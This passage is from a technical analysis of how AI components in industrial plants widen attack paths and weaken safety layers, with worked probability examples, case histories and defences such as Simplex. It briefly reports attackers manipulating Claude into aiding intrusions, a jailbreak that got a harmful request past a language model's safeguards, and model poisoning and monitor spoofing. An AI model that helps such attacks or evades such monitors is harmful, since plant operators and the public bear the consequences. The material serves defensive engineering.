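That conclusion depends on the 70%. If nobody had been watching the tank before, the original chance of undetected success would have been 0.006, and a monitor that caught only 20% of attacks would have reduced it to 0.0048. Even a poor monitor therefore lowers the risk, unless it replaces something better.

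The plant's checks on the setpoint matter just as much. If a harmful value got past them 2% of the time instead of 20%, the path through the model would succeed with probability 0.002. The combined chance of success, before accounting for detection, would be 0.008, about a third higher than without the model.

### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the steps assumes that success at one says nothing about success at the next. Real attackers differ in skill, so someone who gets past the first step is more likely than average to get past the second. Suppose half of all attackers have no chance at any step, while the other half succeed at each step twice as often as in the example. The average for each step is unchanged, but the paths become

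old path = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024

path through the model = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04

The old path is now four times as likely to succeed as before, while the path through the model is only twice as likely, because the old path has more steps at which skill helps the attacker. The probability that at least one path succeeds is about 0.062. Adding the model therefore multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 2.6 instead of 4.3.

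The paths can also depend on each other. If one stolen password opens both the DMZ server and the model's computer, the two paths will tend to succeed or fail together. With the original numbers this hardly matters, because the combined chance must lie between 0.02 and 0.026 however closely the paths are linked.

The same assumption can cause a large error when there are many paths. Miranda and colleagues apply these two formulas to their water-plant design, with probabilities from EPSS, a scoring system that estimates how likely a known flaw is to be exploited. They found 15 paths to one communications module and calculated a total probability of 0.28. But all 15 paths end with the same flaw in the module, which has an EPSS score of only 0.041, and the formula counts that flaw as 15 separate chances. If attackers cannot exploit it, every path fails, so the total should be no more than 0.041.

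A plant can create this kind of dependence itself. If the water company's monitor and setpoint model read the same copy of the historian, an intruder who controls that copy can feed false data to both. A catch rate of 20% would then be too high an estimate for attacks through the model.

### How researchers model mixed paths

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains two catalogues of attack techniques, ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS. ATT&CK for ICS, released in 2020, lists techniques seen in real industrial incidents. According to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), it mainly covers what attackers do at Levels 0 to 2. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes ATLAS as the counterpart for attacks on AI, including poisoning and evasion.

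*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends that testers combine MITRE's catalogues by chaining several ATLAS techniques and taking the surrounding steps, such as the misuse of stolen logins, from general ATT&CK. For the tank, they could take the office break-in from general ATT&CK, the tampering with the model from ATLAS and the harmful setpoint from ATT&CK for ICS. They would still have to work out whether the result of each step meets the conditions for the next, which is the purpose of an attack graph. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) builds such a graph for an industrial control system from ATT&CK for ICS techniques.

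MulVAL, an open-source program first published in 2005, automatically generates logical attack graphs from a set of rules. The survey of its extensions found 38 papers that added rules for more kinds of attack. Bitton and colleagues explain that earlier extensions could not represent poisoning because they had no way to record which data a model learns from. Their graphs could show an attacker's change to a training set only as a change to a file on one computer.

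With their new rules, they generated a graph for a small imaginary company. It has a website, a prediction service open to customers, and a store of training data from which a server retrains the model every hour. One path to fooling the model uses evasion alone. The other is mixed. The attacker exploits a flaw in the web server, then a flaw in the data store, and finally poisons the training data. The risk of a path is the product of its probabilities and its impact:

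evasion alone = 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20

mixed path = 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

Poisoning has twice the impact of evasion, but the mixed path needs more steps, so Bitton and colleagues advise the company to deal with evasion first. That advice depends on where the attacker starts. Someone who can already write to the training data skips both software flaws, which raises the risk of the mixed path to 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23, above the risk from evasion. At a plant, this might be a vendor employee or anyone who has stolen that employee's login. The probabilities are also coarse because they come from three broad severity categories, not counts of real attacks.

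This example includes a model but no plant. The graph by Miranda and colleagues does cover an industrial design, but the only attacks it includes are break-ins to devices. One of those devices is an anomaly detection centre, whose calculated probability of compromise is zero to six decimal places. An attacker can send the centre false readings without compromising it, but the graph has no edge for that attack.

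Experiments have combined inherited and new weaknesses, but only along part of the attack path. The pump demonstration went from an email to a SCADA command, though the SCADA system was a mock-up. Pasikhani and colleagues disturbed real equipment while evading machine-learning monitors, but they assumed the attacker had already broken in. Outside industrial control, *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) used a software flaw and a hardware fault to get a harmful request past the safeguards around a language model. None of these experiments went all the way from an office network through a model to a physical process, so they provide no real numbers for the worked example.

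### The incident record

Public incident reports describe no attack on a plant through one of its own AI components. In the closest cases, the attacker used AI as a tool. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which the attacker used Claude. Claude identified one server as a gateway to systems near the utility's OT, researched the vendor's documentation and generated a list of likely passwords. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT.

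*Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* states that the risks of AI are no longer theoretical, but its real-world example is also of this kind. It cites a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which attackers manipulated Claude into helping them target about 30 organisations.

Attacks with physical effects are rare. Ginter, Hale and Walhof list them each year for the security vendor Waterfall and the news service ICS STRIVE (*2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, 2026). They counted 57 worldwide in 2025 in the industries they track, 25% fewer than in 2024 (Ginter, *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*). Most were ransomware. Attacks by states and politically motivated hackers nearly doubled, but not by enough to offset the fall in ransomware. Peterson (2026), in *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down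 in 2025*, considers the number very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

The absence of an AI route in so few cases is weak evidence that such routes are safe. Suppose one plant in 20 (another invented figure) had a model that could change its process. If attackers chose plants at random, about three of the 57 attacks would have hit such a plant. Even there, a ransomware gang would have had little reason to use the model, since it can stop production by encrypting ordinary computers.

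Some attacks may also go unrecognised. Lee says too many industrial organisations cannot determine after an incident what happened, when or why, because they have invested so little in monitoring their OT. He expects AI to make this worse by adding automated decisions that nobody records properly. If someone tampered with the tank's setpoint model, the log would show a normal setpoint change from the usual server, and the company might well blame a bad forecast.

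Attackers have already reached the kind of equipment that companies want AI to run. Lee describes a December 2025 attack on Poland's distributed energy resources that hit management systems for renewable energy. He attributes it to ELECTRUM, a group that also attacked the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016. He does not report that the group used an AI component to get in.

### While simpler routes stay open

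Attackers may not bother with models while easier ways in remain. According to SANS Institute's *8 Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*, the most consequential activity in 2025 relied on long-standing weaknesses in how plants are built, not on new techniques. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the attackers behind the Siemens S7 campaign use internet scanning services to find PLCs exposed directly to the internet. An attacker who can reach a PLC that way doesn't need the office network or the model.

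Attackers' use of AI strengthens this view because it makes the old routes easier to use. Ghanem argues that AI amplifies familiar stages of an OT attack rather than creating new categories. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models moved physical equipment within minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory tests.

Most attackers today probably take the simplest route, but which route is simplest depends on where they start. For someone who can only send email to a well-defended plant, an assistant with SCADA tools may be easier to exploit than two firewalls. An intruder in the vendor's cloud might be able to alter the next version of a model without access to any customer's network. Some attackers are also patient enough to study unusual routes. Lee says that the group KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops in US infrastructure,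 and a group that does this would learn which setpoints come from a model.

A path through a model may matter most at the plants that have done the most to secure everything else. Ghanem simulated 1,000 attacks on a small factory, each starting with phishing and trying to reach a PLC. With the factory's existing defences, 24.7% of the attacks affected the physical process, compared with 3.3% under the adaptive defence he proposes. Suppose the same factory also had a path through a model that succeeded 2% of the time. That path would raise the attacker's overall chance from 24.7% to 26.2% with the existing defences, a relative increase of 6%, and from 3.3% to 5.2% with the better ones, a relative increase of 59%. The comparison is rough, because the 2% comes from the worked example, where the attacker is already inside the office network.

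## From a wrong output to physical damage

A wrong command to a valve does no damage until the process leaves its safe range, and most hazardous plants have several safeguards to prevent that. An AI component adds the most risk where it weakens more than one of these safeguards at once.

### A wrong command, minute by minute

Suppose a learned controller runs the water tank and opens the inlet valve completely. A 40% opening balances normal demand, so the valve is 60 percentage points too far open. Each extra point raises the water level by 0.01 metres an hour, so the level starts at two metres and rises by 0.6 metres an hour.

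The problem also spreads to other tanks. The extra water comes from a main that feeds them too, so the pressure in the main falls and those tanks receive less. Their PLCs respond by opening their valves further, which lowers the pressure again.

Meanwhile, the water in the first tank reaches one safeguard after another. The table adds two new ones, an interlock and an overflow pipe. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or stops an action under dangerous conditions.

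| Time | Level | Safeguard | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 2.5 m | Alarm, after which the operator closes the valve | Level sensor, operator screen, a person |
| 60 minutes | 2.6 m | Interlock in the PLC closes the inlet valve | Level sensor, PLC, inlet valve |
| 70 minutes | 2.7 m | SIS shuts the second valve | Float switch, its own logic unit, second valve |
| 90 minutes | 2.9 m | Overflow pipe carries the water away | Gravity |

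A pressure vessel has a relief valve instead of an overflow pipe. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure gets too high, so it needs neither electricity nor data.

How many of these safeguards work depends on why the controller gave the wrong output. If it had learned the wrong response, the level sensor would still be correct and all four safeguards could act. If an attacker had caused the error by making the sensor report a low level, the alarm and the interlock would receive the same false reading, and no safeguard would act until the water lifted the float.

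### How long an operator has

The time an operator has to respond is the distance between the alarm and the next limit, divided by the speed of the process. In this tank, the level has 0.2 metres to rise at 0.6 metres an hour, so the operator has 20 minutes before the float switch acts. A tank with a tenth of the floor area would fill ten times as fast and leave two minutes, hardly enough to read the alarm and find the right screen. Limiting the controller's output to 10 points either side of normal would give the operator of the original tank two hours. Protection on an electrical network works in milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene.

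CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The 20 minutes begin when the alarm sounds, so if it never sounds, a slow process helps the operator no more than a fast one.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers estimate how often such a chain ends in an accident with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each protection layer fails:

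accidents per year = initiating faults per year × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

Suppose a control fault occurs 0.1 times a year, the alarm response fails 1 time in 10, and the SIS fails 1 time in 100. The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. (The interlock gets no credit here, since it shares a sensor and a valve with the controller, and the overflow pipe comes in later.)

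The first two numbers are conventional. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, takes the figure of 0.1 a year for a control loop from the international standard for process safety. According to *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), an ordinary safety alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. The guidance treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses as one function, so if any of them fails, the whole layer fails.

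Multiplying is only correct if the layers fail independently. The table shows what happens when they don't.

| What else the fault disables | Alarm response fails | SIS fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The alarm, because the model that misleads the controller also generates it | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The alarm and the SIS, because both rely on the same falsified sensor | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

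In the last row, every control fault leads to an accident, about once every ten years, even though the plant's drawings still show the same number of safeguards.

Careful engineers already allow for the dependence in the second row. Beedle gives the example of a vessel that can burst if it overfills. He gives no credit to the level control loop's alarm when that loop is the cause, but he does when the cause is an operator's mistake. With AI, the dependence can be hard to recognise, because a controller and an alarm model may come from different vendors and run on different computers yet read the same copy of the historian.

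Beedle's main complaint is that LOPA often exaggerates risk. He argues that two control loops in the same system rarely fail together if they use separate input and output cards, so a second loop could reasonably count as a protection layer and cut the calculated risk by a factor of ten. That is sensible for a burnt-out card, but not for a false record in a shared database, which reaches both loops whatever cards they use.

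He also thinks 0.1 a year is too high for most control loops. At that rate, a complex with 200 loops would have 20 dangerous failures a year, which would make it very unreliable. Learned controllers have no comparable record that could justify a lower or higher figure. Even if the learned controller at ENEOS has run for four years without a dangerous failure, a controller that averaged one every two years would have a 14% chance of doing the same.

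### An attacker chooses the moment

The figure of 0.1 for the initiating event applies to random faults. An attacker who can already give the controller a false reading can cause that event at will. Each attempt then leads to an accident with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 if the alarm and the SIS are both intact, 0.01 if only the alarm is disabled, and 1 if both are disabled.

Timing can also change the other numbers. Suppose the SIS fails 1 time in 100 only because technicians switch it off for testing on three or four days a year. A random fault has a 1% chance of falling on one of those days, but an attacker who has read the maintenance schedule will wait for one, when the SIS is certain to fail. Likewise, an alarm response that works nine times out of ten over a year may work far less often at four in the morning on a public holiday.

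Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, extend the method to cover attacks and note that the usual statistical model of random faults describes attacks poorly. They add a separate term for the expected number of attacks each year. The calculation still works as an average, but while a plant has records of sensor failures, it usually has no data for estimating how often it will be attacked.

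### Common-cause failure

When one cause disables several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A standard way to allow for it is to assume that a fraction β of each device's failures affect its duplicate too. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, and each has a 1% chance of being out of order. If they failed independently, both would be out of order 0.01% of the time. With β at 5%, the figure is

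0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0006, or 0.06%

A small shared cause thus makes the double failure six times as likely. When two copies of one model receive the same false data, β is close to 1, and the second copy adds almost no protection.

Within a plant, shared data and shared models give AI components common causes of failure, as when a controller and its monitor have learned from the same historian. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that AI decisions can couple actions more tightly, which raises the risk of cascading failure. In the tank example, a setpoint model that coordinates forty inlets will move them together, whereas forty separate PLCs mostly respond to their own water levels.

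The other kind of common cause is a single model or vendor service used at many plants. Suppose each of the county's forty tanks has a 1% chance a year of a serious model failure. If the failures are independent, the company can expect 0.4 a year, nearly always one at a time. If every failure comes from a bad update that reaches all forty tanks, the expected number is still 0.4 a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all forty fail on the same day. A separate LOPA for each tank would give identical results in both cases, because it covers one accident at a time.

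No public record describes an AI component causing a cascade of this kind. Three well-documented events that involved no AI show how cascades start and what stops them.

### A silent alarm: the 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stalled because of a programming error. Nothing on the operators' screens showed this. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated, the main server failed about half an hour later and its programs, including the stalled one, moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes after that. Both servers ran the same software, so the same fault could disable both.

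Over the next hour, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators heard no alarms and did not act on outside phone calls that suggested trouble. Just before 4:06 pm another major line disconnected, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across an area of eight US states and Ontario with some 50 million people. The task force concluded that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected could have prevented the cascade.

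Protective relays, the devices that disconnect overloaded or faulty equipment, helped spread the outage. The relay on that last line responded to heavy load as if it were a short circuit. As each line dropped out, its load moved to other lines, whose relays then disconnected them too. These disconnections saved much of the equipment from damage but left people without power.

The blackout is good evidence that operators take a lack of alarms to mean that all is well, and that after an hour in which people could act, a process can start to fail within minutes, too fast for them to intervene. It doesn't show that learned monitors fail more often than conventional alarm software, but a learned monitor's failure to raise an alarm can be harder to detect. A simple test signal every minute would have exposed the stalled program in Ohio, whereas a monitor that an attacker has fooled would respond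 to the signal normally.

### An attack on the safety layer: Triton

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the workstation that programs its safety instrumented system (SIS) and used malware, later named Triton, to load their own code into the safety controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent this, but it was set to allow programming. That August, a check between redundant processors inside a controller failed, and the system shut the process down, as it should after an internal fault. Nobody was hurt, and the shutdown led investigators to the malware.

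The 1 in 100 failure probability used for an SIS in LOPA accounts for wear and random faults, but not for an intruder rewriting its program. The attackers may have wanted to disable the SIS before causing an accident by another route, but they were discovered before the rest of their plan became clear.

Neither the Triton attack nor the plant's defence involved an AI model. Triton is relevant to AI only indirectly, through the network link between control and safety systems. Tantawy and colleagues point out that many plants have this link because the control system otherwise can't read the safety system's sensors. Anyone who wants to train a model on those readings has another reason to install the link.

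Their equations show what the link costs. If an intruder can take over the control system with probability B, the SIS directly with probability S, and the SIS through the link with probability L once inside the control system, the chance of losing both is

B × [1 − (1 − S) × (1 − L)]

This leaves out attacks that start at the SIS and move the other way. With invented values of 0.1 for B, 0.01 for S and 0.5 for L, the result is about 0.05, compared with 0.001 without the link. The link therefore makes the loss of both systems about 50 times as likely. A link that can only send data out of the SIS would avoid most of this increase.

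### One weakness at thirty sites: Poland in 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national response teams, describes how they damaged the controllers that grid operators use to supervise the farms. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords, and the damage within a site seems to have been at least partly automated. At two sites, the attackers also disabled protective relays.

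The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. According to the report, the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The report also offers limited evidence that the usual password was a common cause of the damage. Where an operator's computer had a different password, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left that computer undamaged.

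At the larger heat plant, security software blocked the attack. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that at the smaller one, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the intruder came in over a private mobile network, stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down. Contractors were working on site that day, so staff first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. At about 7:30 am, while the intruder was still in the network, staff began resetting the PLCs and loading backups of their programs. No customer lost heat or power.

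The timing was bad for Poland and convenient for the attackers. The country had snowstorms and low temperatures, and it was two days before New Year's Eve. The intruder had scanned the smaller plant's network on a Sunday and connected to its PLCs on Christmas Day. (Who it was remains in dispute. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's security service FSB, while Dragos and another security company, ESET, point to a different one.)

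No AI component was involved here either, and the attackers mainly shut devices down instead of feeding them wrong values. But an AI model could repeat the same weakness at many sites, as the factory passwords did. If a vendor installed the same model at 30 farms, an attacker who took it over could send commands, whereas the attackers in Poland only cut the connection. The danger to the grid would depend on how much generation the model controlled.

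Recovery might also be harder. The heat plant could reload its PLC programs because a correct copy existed and staff could recognise it. After a poisoning attack, an earlier copy of a model may be as wrong as the current one, and nobody can tell by reading it. Resetting the heat plant's PLCs also erased their logs, so a plant that recovers in the same way may destroy the evidence of which readings caused its model's errors.

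### Reliance and the ability to run by hand

LOPA gives an operator's response a fixed value, but the reliability of that response depends on the person's time, training and workload. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* lists false alarms and alarm floods among the factors that reduce it. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the research arm of the British regulator, notes that operators both run the process and are expected to bring it back under control when something goes wrong, which makes their independence difficult to demonstrate.

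AI can weaken this layer even if no one tampers with the alarm. Operators who come to assume that the model would have caught a real problem may respond correctly to fewer alarms. If they responded correctly to only half, an illustrative figure, instead of nine in ten, accidents in the LOPA example would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0005 a year. The plant's drawings would not show this change. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a vibration reading or their own senses.

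Manual operation is the last fallback, and few practitioners are sure their plants can rely on it. In a survey of 696 industrial security practitioners, SANS (2026), a security training organisation, asked whether their critical processes could continue safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or DCS control. 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*).

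In a separate survey, senior security executives were far more confident. All who answered expected production to continue if the company's office systems were completely compromised, 62% of them by switching temporarily to manual controls. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) cautions that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives took part. Seven security vendors sponsored the research. The 40% who don't know are still the most telling group, because staff at a plant that had tried running by hand would know whether it worked.

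Forty-eight hours is also short compared with many real outages. Of the ransomware incidents in the survey, 31% kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months. According to Zorz, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe risk.

SANS did not ask about AI, and losing a model is usually less serious than losing the whole supervisory system. If the water company's setpoint model fails, the PLC keeps controlling the tank. The ENEOS distillation column is a harder case because its learned controller replaced manual control. If that controller fails, operators have to run the column by hand, and after four years some of them may never have done it. The company could keep them in practice by having them run the column manually for a few shifts a year, which would use some extra steam.

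A plant may also lose its model for commercial reasons. Lee expects a correction in the AI market at some point and asks what a plant will do if its vendor's application disappears overnight. The nearest figures are for conventional automation. Hinton reports that 10% of respondents could operate indefinitely if their main vendor vanished, while 58% would have to stop within a year. A vendor's cloud service could stop working much sooner than equipment the plant already owns.

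### How much the independent safeguards stop

Many process engineers would say all this exaggerates the danger, because good plants don't rely on software for their last defence. A false reading can't affect a relief valve. Beedle assumes that a well-chosen valve fails 1 time in 100. Adding one to the worst row of the LOPA table, where neither the alarm nor the SIS works, lowers the estimate from 0.1 accidents a year to 0.001. The overflow pipe protects the tank in a similar way.

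The engineers are probably right about explosions, overpressure and overflows. Even a model that an attacker had badly corrupted probably could not burst a vessel with a working relief valve large enough for the flow. The three events also fit this view. The safety controllers in Saudi Arabia shut the plant down, and the Polish farms kept generating. But the argument requires a plant to keep its last safeguards free of shared sensors and network links, and the attack in Saudi Arabia shows that plants do not always do this.

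Safeguards offer less protection against harm they weren't built to stop. The tank's safeguards all protect against overfilling, so none would act if the learned controller closed the inlet, and the water would fall to the firefighting reserve in two hours. Spoiled product, wasted energy and slow wear often have no independent safeguard either, because engineers reserve the expensive ones for accidents that could kill people.

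Safeguards can also cause harm, because they protect equipment by stopping it. Suppose one bad update opens the inlets at all forty tanks, and each tank's float switch shuts its second valve. Safety systems commonly stay tripped until someone resets them on site. No tank overflows, but none receives water, and at normal demand a tank filled to 2.7 metres runs dry in under seven hours. If the company has two crews and each reset takes an hour including the drive, they will have reached about a dozen of the forty tanks by then.

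## Designs that limit what an AI component can expose

A float switch limits the damage after a model goes wrong, and a plant can also restrict what the model can reach. Most designs for doing either are covered in two sets of official guidance. The NSA (2025) and its partners released the first, the joint guidance on AI in OT, on 3 December 2025. The second, CISA's zero-trust guide of April 2026, doesn't mention AI but covers the networks that AI components join. Under zero trust, a system checks every request by identity and context, wherever on the network it comes from, and its designers assume an intruder is already inside.

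### One-way links

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It typically has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and a detector on the other side, with nothing that could send light back, so no software flaw can reverse the flow.

Suppose the water company replaces its ordinary office link with a diode, sends a copy of the historian's records through it and runs the sticking-valve model outside the plant. The historian gains an exit point but loses the entry point for office queries. The attack surface falls to 14 items, from 21 by the same count with the model inside the plant, and is back to what it was before the company had a model. An intruder who takes over the model's server can no longer use it to reach the PLC.

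CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out without giving the AI system lasting access into the plant. They suggest sending only the summaries or calculated quantities that the model needs, through a staging area that the plant audits. An attacker who stole this data would have less to study than one who stole a full copy of the historian.

A diode doesn't block false readings, and a technician may still act on advice based on them. The receiver can't request a lost record again, so the sender has to repeat its data or some records will be missing. The vendor can't log in to repair anything inside the plant. New versions of any model that runs there have to be brought in another way, often on a USB stick, and CISA calls removable media a significant way in for attackers at isolated plants. A diode also rules out the cloud model that sets the tank's level every hour,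 because the model's output can't get back to the plant.

### Permissions and identities

A plant that needs a two-way connection can still restrict what travels over it. If a PLC can't refuse writes, a gateway in front of it can forward requests to read the level and drop requests to change anything. CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points, so that an optimiser could write only to the setpoint register.

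An intruder on the model's server then can't command the valve directly, but can still send a harmful setpoint if the model has permission to write one. The main drawback is upkeep. If each of the county's forty tanks has 25 data points, someone has to keep 1,000 permissions correct as the equipment changes.

The December guidance recommends giving AI a distinct identity in the logs. CISA's April guide says office and plant login systems should have no direct connection, so that a stolen office password can't be used to log in to plant systems. An assistant that reads email and calls SCADA tools needs a login on each side, which recreates the connection the guide recommends removing.

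The guide also recommends granting some access only when someone needs it. If the vendor retrains the tank's model four times a year and gets a four-hour window each time, a stolen vendor password is useful for 16 hours a year. The exception is emergency access, which CISA calls non-negotiable because locking out an operator can be dangerous. Emergency accounts need to expire quickly and be audited closely because they are attractive targets for intruders.

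### Signed readings and commands

CISA considers digital signatures more important in OT than encryption. If a certificate expires, equipment can still read an unencrypted message and keep operating. If an old PLC can't sign messages, a gateway beside it can send its traffic through a protected tunnel.

In the WADI experiments, the attacker altered readings between the PLCs and the SCADA system, and signatures would have exposed the change. Signatures would not help against an intruder who controls the PLC, because the PLC would sign the false readings too. They also do not protect the wire that carries a 4 to 20 milliamp signal from the level sensor. For networks without secure protocols, CISA suggests the simpler check of looking for devices that send messages too often, since false messages may arrive in addition to the real ones.

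### The Simplex architecture

Permissions and signatures establish who may send a command, but the right sender can still send a dangerous one. The Simplex architecture deals with that problem by letting an unproven controller run the process only while a proven one could still rescue it. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

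- The high-performance controller normally runs the process. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The safe controller is simple enough to verify, and usually performs worse.
- The decision module determines on every cycle which of the two has control.

The design depends on the recoverable region, R, which is the set of conditions from which the safe controller can bring the process back without crossing a safety limit. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the usual switching rule. The decision module takes the current state x and the proposed command u, and predicts the state x′ at the next step:

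if x′ is in R, apply u; otherwise, switch to the safe controller

Suppose the tank must keep at least 1.2 metres of water for firefighting, and the PLC with its old formula is the safe controller. The pump that supplies the inlet stops when the valve closes and takes an hour to restart. At normal demand the water falls by 0.4 metres in that hour, so the PLC must take over at 1.6 metres or higher. The decision module checks the level every 15 minutes, and a closed inlet lowers the water by 0.1 metres between checks.

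1. The level is 1.75 metres and the learned controller commands a closed inlet. The predicted level is 1.65 metres, so the module allows it.
2. Fifteen minutes later the level is 1.65 metres and the command is the same. The predicted level is now 1.55 metres, so the module gives control to the PLC.
3. The PLC restarts the pump. The water falls to 1.25 metres before the inflow resumes, and then rises.

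The module makes the same switch whether the bad command results from poisoned data, a backdoor or an unfamiliar situation. An output limit only slowed the fall in the tank's water level, whereas Simplex stops the fall before the water reaches the reserve.

For a process with several variables, engineers often prove the region with a function that behaves like stored energy:

V(x) = xᵀPx

Here x lists how far each variable is from its target, and the matrix P weights them. If the safe controller always makes V decrease, a process that starts where V is below some value c stays in that region. With two variables, the region is an ellipse. With the pump running, the PLC halves the tank's distance from its setpoint every hour, so V = x² falls by 75% an hour.

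Control should return to the learned controller only when the system is well inside the region, or the two controllers could keep swapping at its edge. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) requires V to fall below a set fraction of c first. On the tank, the PLC might keep control until the water is back at 1.9 metres.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if the safe controller or the decision module misses a cycle. Malware on the learned controller's computer must therefore not be able to stop either one. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts both on a separate chip, where the decision module also monitors the main computer's behavior. Nesti and colleagues divide one chip into two isolated parts. The neural network and Linux run in one, and the sensing, actuation, safe controller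 and monitor run in the other. As long as the isolation holds, a flaw in the inference software is confined to the learned controller's part. Nesti and colleagues tested this design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and warn that badly designed switching can itself make a process unstable.

### The price of caution

The region has to cover the worst conditions expected at the plant, and for the tank, those depend on demand during the hour the pump needs.

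| Demand | Fall in one hour | Level at which the PLC must take over |
|---|---|---|
| Half of normal | 0.2 m | 1.4 m |
| Normal | 0.4 m | 1.6 m |
| Double | 0.8 m | 2.0 m |

If the company uses one boundary for all three, it has to be 2.0 metres, which is the setpoint. The learned controller would then lose control whenever the water was about to drop below the setpoint, so it might not be worth buying.

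Jäger and colleagues lessen this drawback by calculating separate regions in advance for different conditions. While the system runs, the decision module combines only the regions that could apply before a recovery is complete. They also allow several safe controllers, any one of which may be enough to rescue the process. They tested the method on a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. The changing condition was how sharply the path curved. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, because the difficult calculations were already done. For the tank, the method would need a forecast of demand, and an attacker who falsified the forecast could move the boundary.

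Safety filters instead change a dangerous command as little as possible and leave the learned controller in control. Jäger and colleagues object that a filter may have to solve a hard optimisation problem every cycle, and can switch on and off rapidly near a limit, which wears out actuators. Xiong and colleagues tried a fallback that needs no equations for the process, because both the detector and the backup controller are learned. It stopped between 83% and 100% of attacks on 20 simulated controllers. This is useful for a system nobody can model, but it comes with no proof of safety, and the backup could have weaknesses of its own.

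None of these tests involved an industrial plant. Calculating everything a process could do next is much harder for one like the Tennessee Eastman plant, which has 41 measurements, than for a tank, which has one important variable.

### False readings and independent sensors

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the usual Simplex design, in which both controllers use the same sensor data. The proof applies to the true state of the process, but the decision module receives only sensor readings.

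Suppose an attacker makes the tank's level read 0.5 metres too high while every part of the system works as designed. The module keeps the reported level above 1.6 metres before the switch, so the true level can fall to 1.1 metres, which is already below the firefighting reserve. The true level then falls to 0.7 metres while the pump restarts. The PLC refills the tank using the same false reading, so the true level settles at 1.5 metres while the screen shows 2.0.

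Engineers can allow for ordinary sensor error by shrinking the region. If the reading is never wrong by more than 0.1 metres, a boundary of 1.7 metres is enough. But an attacker can falsify the reading by more than that. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) notes that many safety filters assume the controller has access to the true state, and proposes first reconstructing that state from the available sensors. If there are three level sensors and at most one is false, taking the middle reading is enough to do this.

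If a system has only two sensors and they disagree, it may be impossible to tell which is false. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) calculates every state that the readings allow and then requires a command that is safe in all of them. For example, if one sensor reads 2.0 metres and the other 1.5, opening the valve slightly is safe either way. The further apart the readings are, the fewer commands meet this requirement. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies a similar method to a drone and also allows for noise in the sensors that are not under attack.

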